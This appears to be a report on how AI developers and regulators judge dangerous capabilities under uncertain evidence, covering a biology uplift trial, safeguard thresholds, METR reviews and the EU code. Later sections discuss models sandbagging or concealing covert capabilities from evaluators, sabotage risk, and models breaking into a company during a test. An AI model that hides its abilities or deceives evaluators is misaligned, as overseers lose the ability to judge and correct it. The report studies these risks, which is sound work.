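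### Novices in a laboratory

A model that does well on a test may still be of little help to its user, so researchers run uplift trials. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the largest and longest such trial in a physical biology laboratory.

In one trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not language models. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block some biological questions. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The staff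 who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

The main outcome was completing the three central tasks, which four participants with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did. The groups did not differ significantly on this outcome or on any individual task. The group with models had its largest advantage in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group.

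This is weak evidence that the models made no difference, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

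The trial also showed signs of a benefit that its main outcome did not capture. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the group with language models. In this trial, the models seem to have helped people start the tasks and get further, but not finish them.

Part of the problem may have been that participants could not use the models effectively. People who used them more did not do better at growing cells. Participants got useful step-by-step instructions for some tasks, but on others the models often made mistakes, which a novice may not recognise. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show hand movements that are hard to describe in text. During the trial, participants with language models came to see them as less useful, while those without them became more convinced that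 the models would have helped.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used a design closer to an ordinary AI benchmark. Its 57 novices answered written and multiple-choice questions or completed programming tasks. This kind of study can show whether novices can get correct answers from a model, but not whether those answers help in a laboratory.

### Whether the gap will last

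These gaps do not prove that an unusable ability is safe, because people can develop better methods after a model's release. GPT-4 Turbo became far better at exploiting software flaws when another team gave it better tools, without any change to the model. For similar reasons, Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. Their participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and specialised biology tools have since reduced some of the errors that held them back. The models in the study are also now more than a year old.

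Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes two forecasts of how well models will do on a benchmark. One assumes simple prompts and tools, and the other assumes that someone has worked to improve them. A developer could use the difference as a rough estimate of how much usable ability may appear without new training, although a benchmark forecast does not cover the further gap between a model's score and what a person can do with the model.

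On the other hand, some signals never lead to harm, and a developer who treated every signal as dangerous would restrict useful models unnecessarily. In computer security, a leak of public data will not become a threat however much attacks improve. Similarly, a probe of an AI model may have detected only that a prompt is about biology, and no amount of elicitation will turn that into a laboratory skill. A user who doesn't know what to look for may also be unable to get knowledge that the model has never expressed in 1,000 attempts.

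Chip testers can often tell whether an obstacle is permanent. A faster computer will not help an attacker who has to guess all sixteen bytes of a key, whereas a leak that leaves only two bytes to guess is already exploitable. Most of the obstacles researchers have found in AI depend on current methods and users' skill, both of which improve. A claim that a detected ability is unusable is therefore more convincing if the evaluator has tried the most likely ways around the obstacle, such as further training, better tools, or asking the model to check answers instead of producing them. The claim also needs a date, because it describes what people could do with the model at the time of the test.

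## How developers and regulators decide when the evidence is incomplete

When test results are not enough to tell whether a model has a dangerous capability, a developer that requires proof of safety will restrict the model, while one that requires proof of danger will not. Anthropic (2026) called this situation a "zone of ambiguity" when it introduced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its capability thresholds and safeguards. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results were not enough to argue strongly that the risk was high.

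### Three rules and their costs

A developer could wait until someone has demonstrated the capability before applying stronger safeguards, or apply them unless the evidence shows the capability is absent. It could also act on a warning that falls short of proof, such as a score close to the threshold or a suspicious pattern in the model's internal activity. The ISO leakage standard works this way, since a statistical signal alone is enough to fail a chip.

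| When safeguards apply | Who has to prove something | Most likely mistake | Who pays for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **After a demonstration** | Those who think the model is dangerous | Releasing a capable model without safeguards because the testers did not bring out the ability | Victims of misuse |
| **Unless absence is shown** | Those who want to release the model without safeguards | Restricting a model that lacks the capability | Legitimate users and the developer |
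| **After a warning** | Depends on how sensitive the warning is | A false alarm, or a warning that comes too late | Either group |

The best rule depends on how much each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the model has the capability, M the harm to expect from releasing a capable model without safeguards, and F the cost of restricting a model that lacks the capability. If the safeguards work, applying them is the cheaper choice when:

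p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M)

If M is 99 times as large as F, the developer should apply safeguards whenever p is above 1%. Requiring a demonstration means waiting until p is close to 1, which makes sense only if unnecessary safeguards do far more harm than misuse. Few people would say that about biological weapons, but it may be true of lesser harms.

Showing that p is below 1% takes good tests. In Kaur's example, each independent failure by a good evaluation team divides the odds that the model is capable by nine. If the odds start even, one failure leaves a probability of 10%, two leave 1.2%, and three leave 0.14%.

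Nobody can measure M or F precisely, but recent releases give some idea of the harm from unnecessary restrictions. In June 2026 Anthropic released the same model as Claude Fable 5 for the general public and, with fewer restrictions, as Claude Mythos 5 for selected users. Anthropic says it deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, but still barred work such as virology and toxicology.

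The safeguards affected biologists much more than the average user. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that under 5% of sessions across all users triggered any safeguard, and in those sessions an older model answered instead. But for two months, biologists could hardly use the new model for their work.

The developer can reduce F by making its safeguards more precise, even if it learns nothing new about the model's abilities. It can also give vetted users fuller access, as Anthropic does with the Mythos models. Both measures make it easier to justify acting on weak evidence.

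### What developers decided in 2025 and 2026

Most of the published decisions rest on a failure to rule the capability out:

| Date | Decision | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| **May 2025** | Anthropic applies its ASL-3 safeguards | Failed rule-out |
| **2025** | Google speeds up its work on cyber safeguards for Gemini | Warning from test scores |
| **August 2025** | OpenAI treats GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology | Precaution, closest to a failed rule-out |
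| **July 2026** | OpenAI rates GPT-5.6 below Critical in cybersecurity | No demonstration of a complete attack |
| **August 2026** | OpenAI announces that a coming model may be Critical in cybersecurity | Failed rule-out, after strong test results |
| **September 2026** | Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help with known biological weapons | Failed rule-out, after strong test results |
| **September 2026** | Anthropic judges Mythos 5.1 unable to replace rare weapons experts, but adds safeguards | No demonstration of the ability, but a warning from its progress |

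Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards when it could no longer rule out that its newest model had reached the threshold for them. The safeguards include filters that block dangerous content and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. They are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from making chemical or biological weapons.

OpenAI reasoned similarly in August 2025. It defined High capability in biology as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) said that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" of this ability but was applying the safeguards as a precaution. That month OpenAI also released the open-weight model gpt-oss, after worst-case tests suggested that the model would stay below High even with further training. A developer cannot enforce filters on a model that people run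 on their own computers, so OpenAI could not have taken the same precaution with gpt-oss and had to argue that the capability was absent.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows how the standard of evidence can change between capability levels. The company says it is "treating" all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both biology and cybersecurity, which does not commit it to saying they have crossed that threshold. It says more firmly that they fall short of Critical, the highest level. In its cyber tests, the two stronger models found weaknesses and pieces of attacks but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target without human help.

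The conclusion about Critical therefore depends on a failed demonstration, which might have succeeded with a larger budget or better tools. In the same month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Hugging Face is a real company, but whether the attack would meet the definition of Critical depends on which models were involved and how well defended the target was.

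Google's rules include alert thresholds that serve as warnings. In its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, Google said that the Pro model had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level. The company responded by speeding up its work on safeguards.

An alert is useful only if it comes early enough. Anthropic's first policy called for a "6x scaling buffer", a margin meant to ensure that the warning came well before growing models reached the dangerous level. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this margin, and that its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence. Some of its evaluations had also lacked basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low,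 but weak elicitation would delay a warning as well as a demonstration.

The warnings behind the decisions in the table came from ordinary tests in which the model did a task or answered questions. None of the decisions rests on a signal from inside the model. Developers examine their models' internal activity for other purposes. OpenAI uses it to stop unsafe answers while GPT-5.6 is writing them, and Anthropic reports such analyses when assessing whether a model behaves as intended.

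### Anthropic's two biology thresholds

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 applies different standards of proof to two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold, CB-1, covers models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known weapon. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons, and a model crosses it if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

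In tests for the CB-1 threshold, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.58 on virology questions with images, while experts averaged 0.221. Its results on a third test were mixed, and Anthropic doubts that this test predicts success in a laboratory. Anthropic concluded only that the model "may cross the CB-1 threshold", and it applied the safeguards.

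These scores demonstrate knowledge and planning, but the threshold is about what a person could do with the model's help. Nobody can responsibly demonstrate that by having a novice make a weapon. A rule that required a literal demonstration would therefore not apply in biology until someone had caused harm. Trials with harmless substitutes come closer to a demonstration. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial of this kind but found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

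For CB-2, Anthropic relied mainly on the judgement of experts, who rated the model's help from 0 to 4. The median rating among biologists was 2, meaning the model saved them meaningful time. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. With so few raters, one person's opinion can change the result considerably. No expert gave the model a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist.

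In another exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two included plant disease specialists, and the other three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best general team beat a specialist team on every measure. The model had apparently made up for much of the missing expertise, which is close to what CB-2 describes.

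Anthropic nevertheless judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2, citing the model's lack of original ideas, its poor strategic judgement, and mistakes that only an expert would notice. It still restricted access to advanced biology, as it had with Mythos 5. Anthropic had also placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, but called that "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The decision to restrict access is easier to understand as a response to a warning than as the result of a pass/fail test.

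Anthropic handled doubts about a test of political manipulation differently from doubts about its biology tests. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy and used simulated people as targets. In biology, it had assumed that the model was over the CB-1 threshold because of high scores on imperfect tests. The difference may be justified, since biological weapons could do far more harm, but Anthropic would need to explain its reasoning for outsiders to predict its next decision.

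### Automated research and the missing upper limit

Developers also find it hard to rule out dangerous capabilities in AI research. Anthropic sets a threshold for models that could replace or greatly speed up large teams of researchers, because very rapid progress could outrun efforts to control it. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but said that ruling out the capability was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage Anthropic's work.

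METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's wider case for the same model and found the evidence inadequate. The evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of information that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research. This is troubling for release decisions, because some of the best evidence of safety did not exist until people were already using the model.

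A month later, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It wanted to quickly find an upper limit on the model's ability, but Mythos 5 did too well for the tasks to provide one. METR concluded from these results, the trend in earlier models and some information from Anthropic that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The tests alone could not establish this, though it may be a reasonable estimate.

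Anthropic gave two reasons for judging that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold. It had not observed a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress that it could attribute to AI, and the model was not close to replacing its researchers. The first reason is that a doubling has not been proven. If the rule required proof of safety, Anthropic would have to show that the speed-up was less than twofold.

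According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The threshold of 2 lies inside that range, so Anthropic may well have passed it but has not clearly done so. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the standard requires demonstrating that the threshold has been reached or ruling that out. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 was still below the threshold.

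In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

Outsiders cannot easily check either side. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer is hard to enforce if only the developer and one reviewer can see the evidence.

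### A safety case that depends on limited ability

Capability judgements also matter when the main concern is the model's own behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer did not intend, are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. It first claims that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", roughly the skills a model would need to act against its developer unnoticed. Later claims concern the models' alignment and the company's safeguards.

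In October, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk as of July was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also suggested to them that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

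How long the low rating lasts depends on the reason for it. If good safeguards kept the risk low, a somewhat more capable model with the same safeguards might be about as safe. If the models are safe because they are not yet able to do serious damage, the argument for a low rating gets weaker with every improvement in capability. By September, Anthropic was reporting that Mythos 5.1 had somewhat stronger covert capabilities than its predecessors, although it did not think they raised the risk above the level in the August report.

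The argument also depends on showing that a model lacks strong covert capabilities, which is unusually hard because a model that had them might be able to hide them from the tests. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise evaluations more often, than it believes. Better elicitation would help only if it worked on a model that was trying to conceal its abilities.

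The review was less independent than a certification by an outside laboratory. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the text, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR staff much broader access.

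### What the EU code requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) puts most of the burden on the developer. Signing is voluntary, but a developer can use the code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. A company that has signed the safety and security chapter may release one of the most advanced models only after finding that the model's "systemic" (large-scale) risks are acceptable.

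The code requires developers to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation in the tests behind that finding. They must also minimise the risk that the tests will understate the model's abilities and the risk that the model will deceive its evaluators, for example by sandbagging. The code suggests giving the model more computing time and better tools, improving the prompts and training the model further. The elicitation must also match what realistic attackers could do and the conditions in which people will use the model.

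Matching attackers is a lower standard than outdoing them, which Barnett and Thiergart proposed. If a team is only as good as a typical attacker, one of many real attackers may succeed where the team failed. The code partly allows for this by requiring a safety margin to cover uncertainties, including under-elicitation. It does not say how large the margin should be, so two developers with the same test results could reach different decisions.

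Other laws focus more on disclosure. Anthropic notes that California and New York have begun to require the largest developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Outsiders can then see which rule a company says it follows, but the company still has a lot of freedom to choose that rule and judge the evidence.

### Whether precaution is arbitrary

Critics may reasonably ask how a developer decides to apply safeguards if it doesn't have to prove that they are needed. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's threshold judgements "a function of vibes". The company collects a lot of data, sees that the new model is somewhat better than the last, and decides whether the difference is large enough. In one of the biology exercises for Mythos 5.2, graders gave no team's plan more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but Anthropic had not said what score would mean that the model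 had crossed CB-2.

Mowshowitz agrees with that decision and thinks most such judgements turn out well. The concern is that a series of small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any model looking different enough to cross the threshold. A score announced in advance would not guarantee an early warning, since the test might measure the wrong thing, but it would prevent a developer from raising the standard after seeing the result.

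Thresholds can change too. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its definition of the CB-2 threshold, saying the new version better reflected the danger it was worried about. It published the revised policy with the changes marked, so readers can compare the wording, but they cannot easily tell whether a revision corrects a poor definition or keeps the next model below the threshold.

Precaution may also reduce the incentive to measure. Anthropic says that when it already has the necessary safeguards, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold. This saves effort and may make no practical difference for that model. But measuring the model's capabilities would still help estimate the harm that could follow if someone gets around the filters or steals the weights. Other developers and governments also need evidence before they will accept burdensome restrictions, and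 Anthropic concedes that its uncertainty has made "a weak external case" for collective action.

The main reply is that waiting for proof is also risky. By the time a long laboratory trial gives a clearer answer about a model, its developer may have replaced it, and people may have been using the newer one without safeguards. Applying safeguards first avoids this, as long as the developer still measures the capability afterwards. So far OpenAI and Anthropic have largely kept measuring. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 devotes about eleven pages to tests of biological and chemical capability, although the company was treating the models as High anyway. Anthropic published its CB-1 scores for Mythos 5.1 after deciding to assume the model had the capability.

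This reply is weaker at the highest levels of capability. An unnecessary filter is a nuisance, but a developer can loosen it fairly quickly, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 after about two months. The strongest protections are much more expensive, and some may be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a study by the research organisation RAND which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". A developer that cannot apply the safeguards it considers necessary must withhold the model or accept the risk, and either choice will be hard to defend if the developer has never measured the capability well.
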